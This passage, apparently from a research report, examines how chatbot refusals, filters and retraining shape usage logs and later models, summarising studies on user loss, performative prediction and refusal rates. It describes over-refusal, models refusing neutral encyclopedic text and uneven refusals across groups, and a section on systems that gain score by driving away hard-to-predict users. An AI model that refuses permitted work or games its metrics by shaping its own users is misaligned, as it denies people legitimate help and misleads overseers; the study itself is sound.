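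The classifier began with the shared rule, which worked well for both groups. Then chance fluctuations left slightly fewer users in one group, training shifted the rule towards the other, and the neglected users began to leave faster. In most runs, accuracy for the neglected group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group supplied almost none of the data. Under these assumptions, if 1,000 users arrive and half the members stay each round, the neglected group settles at about 2,000 users rather than dying out. But the favoured group keeps nearly everyone and grows by almost 1,000 users a round, so it eventually far outnumbers the other.

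A system that serves two groups equally well at the start can still come to favour one of them. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want terse answers and half want long ones, and the developer aims for the average length. Both halves are equally dissatisfied. If a few more users who want terse answers join, the average moves towards them, and more of the other users become dissatisfied and leave. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this balance is unstable when the model minimises squared error and retention falls exponentially as error rises, so even a tiny imbalance grows.

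Their evidence from people is more limited. They trained autocomplete systems on about 366,000 tweets, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. Online workers used one of these systems to retype tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed the 1,000 responses into the formula and simulated the later rounds, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The study therefore recorded what people said after one session, not whether they stopped using the system, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

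The researchers also tested a training method that concentrates on the users with the highest errors and does not require information about which group they belong to. In the simulated rounds, it raised retention among people typing African-American English from 0.7 to 0.85 and lowered it only slightly for the others.

Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that people leave because the system makes errors. Their model needs one change to cover refusals, because a refusal can be correct under the company's policy and still drive someone away. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) considers both kinds of departure. Someone using a system that checks identity by voice stays if it classifies her correctly, whereas a loan applicant stays if the lender approves her. The pharmacologist is more like the loan applicant, so a more accurate filter would keep her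 only if she got more answers as a result.

Chatbot users also have reasons to stay that neither paper includes. A biologist may put up with refusals because Fable is good at statistics, or because her employer pays for it. If she leaves, the company loses her statistics questions too. The formula assumes constant arrivals, but a company with a reputation for refusing biologists would presumably attract fewer of them. Testing any of this requires data on how many people leave for good after refusals.

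### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

User loss is one example of how a model can change the data later used to judge and retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of later work, such effects occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

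When a company deploys a model with settings θ, it collects data D(θ). It retrains by finding the settings that best fit D(θ), then deploys the new model, collects new data and repeats the process. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it already fits the data from its own deployment as well as possible, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

Retraining can settle on a stable model that is not the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75 per cent. But setting θ to 0.33 would give a lower average squared error. Although the forecast would be too high, at 83 per cent against a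 true 77 per cent, the coin would be more biased and therefore easier to predict. A developer who judges a chatbot by its performance on its own traffic could likewise favour a version that attracts easier traffic.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In their condition, ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, β limits how sharply the slope of the training error can change, and γ is the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

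Abrupt reactions to a model can make it swing back and forth as it is retrained. For example, a company might retrain a misuse filter on whatever traffic it receives. When it sees few attacks, it relaxes the filter, so attackers arrive and their attacks fill the next batch of data. The company then tightens the filter, the attackers leave, and the traffic looks harmless again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same pattern, in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

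The convergence guarantee does not extend to large language models, because a large neural network's training error does not curve upwards around a single minimum. This gap in the proof is not evidence that retraining a chatbot fails to converge.

Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped this assumption and let the data depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. They found conditions under which retraining still converges, and they considered groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. This fits chatbots better, because users may take time to learn that a policy has changed. When Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August 2026, some biologists had presumably given up on Fable and did not hear about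 the change for a while. The early logs from the new filter would then understate how many biology questions Fable could eventually receive.

### A stable source of real data

The older theory mostly covers models that weakly influence their data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studied models with a strong influence, assuming that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For instance, how long people watch a video depends partly on its quality, which the model does not affect, and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the platform's prediction.

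Suppose quality determines 10 per cent of the outcome and the previous prediction determines 90 per cent. Each round of retraining keeps 90 per cent of the old error, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If the model's influence is stronger, predictions can grow without limit unless training penalises large ones. With a suitable penalty, retraining recovers the stable part up to a scaling factor, so the platform would rank the videos correctly by quality, but its predicted watch times could be wrong.

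Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn from a mixture of real text and text written by their predecessors. If λ is the share written by the previous model, then under ideal conditions

new model = (1 − λ) × real source + λ × previous model

where each term stands for the probabilities given to the possible next words. The starting error shrinks to λ to the power t after t rounds. A steady 10 per cent of real data is therefore enough to remove most of the error within a few dozen rounds. Even a shrinking share can be enough, if it shrinks slowly. Real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all the error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it in place for ever.

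These results are less reassuring if the company keeps its old data, as Hardt says practical pipelines usually do, because each new batch then makes up a smaller fraction of the pool. If real text makes up a tenth of every batch, the error after t rounds falls roughly as t to the power −0.1, and cutting it to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds instead of 22. If half of every batch is real, it takes about a hundred. Real data steadies retraining in both cases, but with only a tenth it works too slowly to be of practical use to a company that releases a few models a year.

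Hardt's equation applies separately to each context, meaning the text that the model has to continue, so how often each context appears makes no difference, "provided every relevant context remains represented". By that reasoning, a model would learn biology as well from 1.9 per cent of the records as from 10 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because their classifier had to apply a single simple rule to everyone, so improving it for one group made it worse for the other. Hardt's ideal model has unlimited data and can fit every context exactly. Real language models are somewhere in between, because they can learn about venom without getting worse at planning holidays, but they won't learn much about it from ten conversations.

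Refusals can violate Hardt's proviso by removing a context altogether. If no toxicology conversation reaches training, the equation does not apply to toxicology, and the model's answers there depend on what it generalises from other subjects.

They can also break it while the question stays in the data. The equation applies to each context separately, so λ can also differ between contexts. Real text might make up a fifth of the material on holidays and none of the material on toxicology, where every recorded answer is the previous model's refusal. Then λ is 1 for toxicology, and the new model refuses as often as the old one, even though the average share of real data across all subjects could look healthy. If the recorded answers all come from Opus through the fallback, the wrong source, Opus, becomes the stable one.

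Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the model will approach its stable source. If that source consists of consumers who did not opt out of training, retraining will reproduce their habits and omit everyone else's.

It is also debatable how much of a chatbot's log counts as real data, because the model wrote most of the words in a typical conversation. A developer who trains a model to imitate logged answers is therefore adding mostly synthetic text, even though real users wrote the prompts. Hardt's results for language models cover this kind of imitation, but not reinforcement learning from ratings, where the new model need not copy the old one's answers and the danger is that the ratings may reward the wrong behavior.

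Under Hardt's simplest equations, three successive models are enough to calculate a model's influence on its own data. The calculation fails if anything else changes the conditions between rounds, and AI companies often change their filters and terms between releases. An outsider who compared three versions of Claude could not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of a new biology filter.

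### Systems that change their own users

A chatbot's ratings can improve because its answers get better or because its least satisfied users leave. Suppose 80 casual users approve of 90 per cent of answers and 20 specialists approve of 40 per cent. If everyone rates equally often, the overall approval rate is 80 per cent. If all the specialists leave, it rises to 90 per cent even though the answers are no better.

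Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that benefit from changing their own inputs. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a distribution shift caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift is not always harmful, since a working collision alarm will reduce the number of collisions in its future data. But a news recommender can also raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

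An opportunity like this matters only if the system learns to use it during training. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though it did not exist. A recommender trained only on immediate clicks cannot learn that losing difficult readers would benefit it in the long term. The researchers asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

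One test was a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it an extra half-point now but loses it a whole point in the next round. The researchers wanted an agent that cares only about the present, so it ought to defect, and agents that used a standard learning method did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. No single agent had to plan ahead, because agents that happened to cooperate tended to score higher and were copied more often.

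AI companies could create a similar effect by accident. Suppose a company tries several versions of a chatbot on live users for a month and keeps the one with the best average ratings. Each version may have been trained on single answers, without being rewarded for influencing who uses it. The company's choice could still favour a version that annoyed specialists into leaving before the month ended.

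Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers grew more loyal when they saw articles they liked, and their interest in a topic rose each time the site put it at the top. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed the audience faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more drift in the audience than ordinary training, but only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results show how much the training method can add to it, not whether real news sites or chatbots behave this way.

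The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents between separate copies of the environment, so that no agent would benefit from an audience it had shaped. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Companies can more easily count every departing user as a failure when they compare versions, and they already have a commercial reason to notice lost subscribers. But this corrects the score only for people who had an account, because those whom an access policy turned away at sign-up are not counted for any version.

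## What usage logs show about who asks and for what

In theory, a system can drift towards the users it keeps, so it matters who those users are. Companies and outside researchers have sorted millions of conversations by topic, purpose and country. Their studies cover one part of the feedback loop, the make-up of recorded use, and many of the conversations had passed through some of the same filters as training data before being counted.

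### ChatGPT and Claude

In September 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published a study of 1.5 million conversations on its consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, about 30 per cent of consumer use was for work. Three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing, while coding was a niche activity. The researchers classed 49 per cent of messages as "asking", 40 per cent as "doing" (drafting or programming, for example) and 11 per cent as "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play.

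The user base changed quickly. Among users whose names the researchers could class as typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

OpenAI publishes regular updates through a project called Signals, documented in *Download data and methodology* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that by autumn 2026 practical advice was the largest category of consumer requests, at 28.1 per cent, and coding help had fallen to 4.6 per cent. Work requests had dropped from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). A model trained on a random sample of chats from 2024 would therefore face a distribution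 shift in 2026 even if OpenAI had never changed its policies.

Work use of ChatGPT can grow even as its share of the total falls, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that work and personal use were both still growing. Some work may also have moved to products that Signals doesn't count. In its update for early 2026, OpenAI (2026) warned that leaving out Codex and its business and education products understates use at work and in education. For example, a programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex is no longer counted in the coding figures, even if they write as much code with AI as before.

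Signals also leaves out some users. For the data from July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI sampled 100,000 conversations a month, excluding deleted content and users who had opted out of training or gave an age under 18. The sample therefore represents ChatGPT users as a whole poorly, though it matches the conversations that OpenAI may train on fairly well. The match isn't exact, since OpenAI may train on a rated chat even if the user has opted out, and King and colleagues inferred that it probably trained on teenagers' chats too.

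Because the two pools are so similar, Signals can't show how opt-outs change the training data. If lawyers opt out more often than other users, legal questions will be scarce in both pools, and a developer who compares them won't notice the shortage. Bans have a similar effect on every study of this kind, because banned users send no more messages to sample.

The unit of counting also affects the results. The 2025 study picked one message at random from each sampled conversation. Signals samples messages directly, so a conversation with 50 messages counts 50 times as much as a conversation with one. This gives more weight to whatever heavy users do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which small talk was the main category whose share of conversations grew as people used ChatGPT more. A count of messages will therefore probably make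 companionship look more common than a count of people would.

Claude's mix of uses differs from ChatGPT's. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier editions sampled a single week. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, personal use rose from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of what Claude produced there, well above the 4.6 per cent of ChatGPT requests that ask for coding help, although the companies define their categories differently. The Claude figures exclude Anthropic's dedicated coding tool.

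Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 per cent of Claude use, though these occupations make up 4 per cent of American jobs. But tasks don't reliably show a user's occupation. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions and found that managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions. Managers presumably use Claude for other tasks, so inferring occupations from logged tasks would miss most of them.

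Women made up 12 per cent of the linked survey respondents. This figure doesn't measure women's share of Claude users, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women used Claude Code less than men even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation, which suggests that a change in who uses Claude would change what people ask it to do.

Anthropic has also let outsiders design studies of its logs. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo.

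According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the samples came only from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and METR's sample of Claude Code sessions came only from people who had agreed to training. Anthropic also redacted or removed summaries that described how users got around its safeguards. The affected groups held about 3 to 4 per cent of the conversations it reviewed in each study. The usage policy's effect on what people typed is most visible in those conversations, so outside researchers lack some of the most useful evidence about it. Anthropic's system also drops any group with too few users, which would probably remove conversations about venom pharmacology.

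### Conversations that users donate or publish

Researchers can avoid some of these filters by asking users for their records. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Each export contains the user's whole history, so the data shouldn't exclude people who opted out of training.

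Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in every country under Anthropic's categories for purpose. That is higher than the personal share of Claude conversations, even at weekends, though the samples differ in many ways besides the chatbot. The share of conversations in which people expressed themselves grew from a few per cent to about a fifth or more, whereas OpenAI's 2025 study put it at 11 per cent of messages.

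Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used an algorithm to group the conversations without preset topics. It found clusters of religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, self-reflection in Brazil, and health and wellness in India and Brazil. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* instead emphasises Indian users' strength in data analysis, coding and education. Part of the difference comes from the categories, because OpenAI's "practical guidance" includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice. A developer that used such a category to check its training data could lose all the religious questions and see only a small dip in practical guidance.

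The donated histories have their own selection bias. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work, and two-thirds of their participants were men. Few had salaried office jobs, so they probably use AI for work proportionally less than office staff do. People who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine don't appear in the data.

In the United States, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work. OpenAI found that about a third of requests are for work. Both findings could be true, because Rutgers treats work as one of 28 subjects, whereas OpenAI classifies requests by purpose. A nurse's question about a drug dose could therefore count as health in the Rutgers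 study and work in OpenAI's.

Researchers without a panel often turn to public collections. WildChat contains millions of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, all from one website that hosted a demonstration model and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers. Both descriptions come from *ShareChat* (2025), which introduces a third collection, of chats that users had shared publicly.

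Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think all such datasets skew towards technical users, because people had to seek out an unusual website or choose to share. Anthropic thinks WildChat skews towards casual and creative use. Both may be right, since a group can be more technical than the general public and still ask for more stories than Claude's users do. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

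Shared chats are also a poor guide to each company's audience. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted 129,584 conversations in one release of the ShareChat data. ChatGPT accounted for 73 per cent of them and Claude for 0.7 per cent. Those proportions depend on how many people use each chatbot, how often they share chats and how easily researchers can collect the links.

### Role-play, coding and the choice of model

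If stricter rules push some users towards looser services, each developer sees a different slice of demand. The best place to look for this is a service where switching is easy, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 300 models from many companies and lets the customer pick the model each time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a study of over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write.

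OpenRouter's software sorted about 0.25 per cent of prompts into topics, using the first 1,000 characters of each, and the researchers never saw the text. The software did this only for customers who had agreed to it in return for a discount, so the topic figures probably over-represent people who care more about price than privacy. The topic figures start in May 2025.

Counting tokens also raises coding's share of usage, because programming requests routinely include more than 20,000 tokens of existing code. If 90 chats use 1,000 tokens each and 10 coding sessions use 20,000 each, coding makes up 10 per cent of conversations but 69 per cent of tokens. Counting tokens lowers the share of topics with short conversations. Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. This effect may be one reason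 why health was a low-volume category on OpenRouter but the biggest subject in the Rutgers panel.

The developers' profiles on OpenRouter were very different:

| Developer | Main uses in 2025, by share of its tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80%; very little role-play |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each by late 2025; science fell from over half to under 15% |
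| Google | Programming about 18%, science about 10%, legal and policy questions 5%; also translation |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80%, until late November |
| DeepSeek | Role-play, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Programming, 40–60% |

Role-play made up about 52 per cent of the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models attract role-players partly because they often have looser content filters. The trend over 2025 fits this explanation. Proprietary models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70 per cent in May to 42 per cent late in the year, while the share of open-weight models from outside China rose from 22 to 43 per cent.

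This is only weak evidence that rules drove people away. The researchers don't link the shift to any change in a company's rules, and market shares don't track individuals, so proprietary models could have lost share because new role-players chose something else. Only about 15 per cent of role-play tokens carried the "adult" label, so bans on sexual content can't directly explain most of the traffic, although filters can also interfere with violent or dark stories.

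Price is another possible explanation. DeepSeek's V3 cost about 39 cents per million tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 about $1.94, a difference that matters to a hobbyist who plays for hours. Across all models, a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But expensive models also tend to be better, so we can't infer from this comparison how many role-players would return to Claude if it became cheaper.

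People used DeepSeek mostly for entertainment and Qwen mostly for programming, although both are cheap, open-weight Chinese models. Price and open weights therefore can't fully explain how people use a model. Each model's strengths probably matter too, since Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had released a successful coding model.

Marketing and product design can quickly change who uses a model and what they use it for. Developers dominated xAI's traffic until late November 2025, when role-play and academic questions grew noticeably. The change coincided with a promotion that made an xAI model free in some consumer apps. OpenAI's traffic also varies by product. Programming accounts for 29 per cent of its tokens on OpenRouter, while coding help accounts for 4.6 per cent of requests on consumer ChatGPT. Some of that gap comes from counting tokens in one case and requests in the other, but a programmer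 building software also has good reason to choose OpenRouter regardless of the rules.

The trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* provides better evidence on how product design affects use. Among participants free to talk about anything, those given an engaging voice mode made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. The trial assigned modes at random, so a preference for voice chat is unlikely to explain the difference. No study of OpenRouter's traffic has a comparable test of how usage rules affect requests. Researchers could follow the same accounts before and after a single developer tightened its filter, and check whether the affected requests moved to another model while the rest stayed.

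Country limits should affect who uses a model more directly than content rules do, since people who can't get an account can't use the model at any price. Aubakirova and colleagues report language and region only for all developers combined. English made up 83 per cent of tokens and simplified Chinese 5 per cent, while Asia's share of spending rose from about 13 to 31 per cent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that Anthropic's own reports found Claude use heavily concentrated in rich countries, but either subscription prices or access policy could produce that pattern.

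It is therefore plausible that rules lead some role-players to switch models, but we can't tell from these logs how many. OpenRouter's profiles also don't show what data each developer trains on. Requests to Claude through OpenRouter arrive through the API, and Anthropic doesn't train on API data by default. With an open-weight model, another company may run the software, so the developer may never receive the conversation. If a role-player leaves ChatGPT for such a model, OpenAI stops receiving her conversations, but a competing developer may not receive them either. If she runs the model on her own computer, those conversations won't appear in any of the logs discussed here.

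A topic can be rare in a log because few people care about it or because a rule kept it out, as one did with biology in Fable 5's first weeks. Even an accurate count of requests doesn't show how they will affect the next model. Finding that out would require training models on different mixes of requests and comparing them.

### Who rates answers

Only some of these users rate responses, and there is very little public evidence about who they are. When OpenAI announced its 2025 study, it called "asking" a highly rated category but did not say in the announcement what share of messages people rate or how raters differ from other users. The high ratings could therefore reflect better answers or more generous raters.

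Even small differences in how often people rate conversations can skew the ratings. In a hypothetical example, professionals have 1,000 of 10,000 conversations and rate one in 50, while casual users have the other 9,000 and rate one in 200. The professionals then supply 20 ratings and the casual users 45, so a group with 10 per cent of the conversations provides 31 per cent of the ratings.

A company could check for this by comparing rated and unrated conversations on topic, length and the user's apparent mood. Anthropic's pilot suggests that judging mood is feasible, since the Oxford group found that people tended to seem satisfied when Claude simply helped and to push back when it refused or disagreed. However, Claude assigned those labels, and Anthropic warns that Claude will judge every conversation if it is required to, even when the text contains little evidence. Before relying on such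 labels, a company would need to check them against what users say when asked directly, including users who never press the thumbs button.

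## How refusals and blocks change what is recorded

When a model refuses a request, the log lacks the answer and may also lack whatever the user would have typed next. Missing answers are easy to count, but missing follow-ups have to be estimated, because no log shows what the user would have done if the model had answered. One researcher has made this estimate for older chatbots, and Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of what the filters on its Fable models block. This evidence covers how a company's rules affect the conversations on record, but not how those conversations affect a later model.

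### Whether people carry on after a refusal

People who get refusals tend to ask for different things from people who get answers, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), by Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics, addresses this by using the randomness in models' answers. One request, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the wording was identical, chance largely decided which conversations got the refusal, much as it decides which patients get the treatment in a drug trial.

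Few prompts have an exact twin, so Kireyev also used a statistical adjustment. Software turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and added a score for how risky it looked. From these, a prediction model estimated m, the chance that the user would have continued if the chatbot had answered. The effect of a refusal is then roughly

average of (Y − m) over the refused conversations

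where Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if she didn't. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests m was 0.29, so that user, who left after the refusal, adds −0.29 to the sum. The answered conversations provide a correction. If users continued less often after answers than m predicted, m was too high, and the method shrinks the estimated effect to match.

Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four models appear in two sets of conversations each, which makes 19 pairs of model and set, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. All the conversations are in English and begin with a message that a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky.

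| Model | Conversations | Change in share of users who continue (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
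| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
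| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, the interval excludes zero, so refusals drove some users away. The other six show no significant effect. GPT-4.1-mini's interval is so narrow that any effect must be tiny, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's is wide enough to allow a moderate loss or a large gain.

Adjusting for differences in prompts greatly changes the result for some models. Koala-13b users who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who got an answer, but the gap shrinks to 3 points when the prompts are comparable. People who send risky prompts often stop early whatever the model does, so the raw gap includes many who would have left anyway. A company that estimated its losses from raw logs could overstate them several times over.

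The method works only if the model sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of the risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90 per cent. So few comparable answers remained that the interval was 23 points wide, and Kireyev left the model out of the main results. The same coverage problem makes the strictest filters the hardest to study from a company's own logs.

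The total loss depends on how often a model refuses and how users react. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused about 4 per cent of the risky prompts, and the November version refused about 16 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the effects in the table gives about 7 lost continuations per 1,000 risky prompts for the older version and 22 for the newer one, even though users were less likely to stop after a refusal by the newer version.

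Kireyev also had an AI judge classify what users typed when they continued after a refusal. Of the messages that contained text, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the refused request and another 20 per cent tried to get past the refusal. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer. To a developer that treats continuing a chat as preference feedback, the estimate of +8.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo could suggest that people liked its refusals, when most of them were asking for the same thing again. The estimate fell to +1.9 when Kireyev compared only conversations by different users.

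The results have held up fairly well to checks. When a second AI judge decided which answers counted as refusals, six of the seven significant losses remained significant. But the two judges' labels differed sharply for GPT-4o-mini on general traffic. The second judge classed as compliance 82 per cent of the answers the first had labelled refusals, probably because the model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. The wording of a refusal may matter too. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the loss was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones.

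The study's only outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. It can't distinguish a user who gives up and opens a new chat a minute later from one who cancels her subscription, so it doesn't supply the retention rate that Hashimoto and colleagues' model of user loss requires. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45 per cent of people who abandoned it for good did so after one failed exchange, but a failed exchange with a banking chatbot need not be a refusal. Kireyev also warns against applying the study's figures to consumer products, because both collections attract enthusiasts and testers. The newest model in either collection dates from April 2025.

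### Votes against refusals

Refusals also affect ratings. Kireyev reports that Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that an answer's win rate fell from 36 to 8 per cent when it refused on ethical grounds. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, which removes part of the problem that inflated Koala's raw gap. But Pasch made no causal adjustment, and models that refuse often may also be weaker in other ways.

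If a developer trained a reward model on such votes without correcting them, the model would score an ethical refusal about 1.9 points below an ordinary answer. This estimate counts every comparison that a response fails to win as a loss. The usual formula then converts the 36 per cent win rate for ordinary answers into a score difference of −0.58, and the 8 per cent rate for ethical refusals into −2.44. The estimate is rough because the Arena also allows ties. Reinforcement learning on that score would push the new model towards answering, including when the usage policy requires it to decline.

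A downvote on a refusal to write a phishing email looks the same in the data as a downvote on a refusal to explain a blood test. The user is a good judge of the second refusal but a poor judge of the first, because a phishing email harms someone else. A reward model can tell the two apart only if it learns from the prompt which refusals people with no stake in the answer would endorse, and the votes don't contain that information.

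A developer could send prohibited requests to raters who apply the company's policy, which would build the policy directly into the reward model. Or it could drop all votes on refusals. That would prevent the reward model from learning to penalize refusals in general, but also throw away complaints about needless ones.

### Differences between groups and topics

Models can refuse requests about some groups more often than others, so the gaps in a log can differ by social or political group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hostile requests, such as an essay arguing that a certain group should not hold senior jobs. They filled each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A consistent model would refuse a given template for every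 group or for none.

Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. Gemini and Llama complied least often with requests to attack transgender people, but GPT-4o's compliance did not differ significantly by gender.

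For these requests, refusing is normally the right response, so the unevenness is mostly in failures to refuse. A log of them would contain more finished attacks on Americans than on Mexicans. A model trained to imitate that log without filtering could learn the same difference, although Khorramrouz and Levy did not test this. They varied the target of the request but not the person making it, so their results can't be used to tell whether some users get more refusals than others.

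Topics can also disappear from the record partway through a year. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests models every two weeks. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text about 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 topics that China's internet censors heavily restrict. They chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so the topic is the most likely reason for a refusal.

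Overall refusal rates were only 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, but they varied widely by model and topic. Unlike OpenAI's models, DeepSeek refused topics sensitive in China at high rates. GPT-4.1's refusals on material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send the pills by post. OpenAI had announced neither change. The timing alone doesn't show that politics caused these changes, which Dai and colleagues present as leads for further investigation.

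Few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused, but they show that the date of a log matters. If GPT-5 treated ordinary questions about abortion pills in the same way, logs from August and September would differ even if users' interests had stayed the same. Refusal rates can also change while the model stays the same. One fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4 per cent of Kireyev's risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4 per cent the following March, probably because people asked different things.

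### Fallbacks on Claude Fable 5

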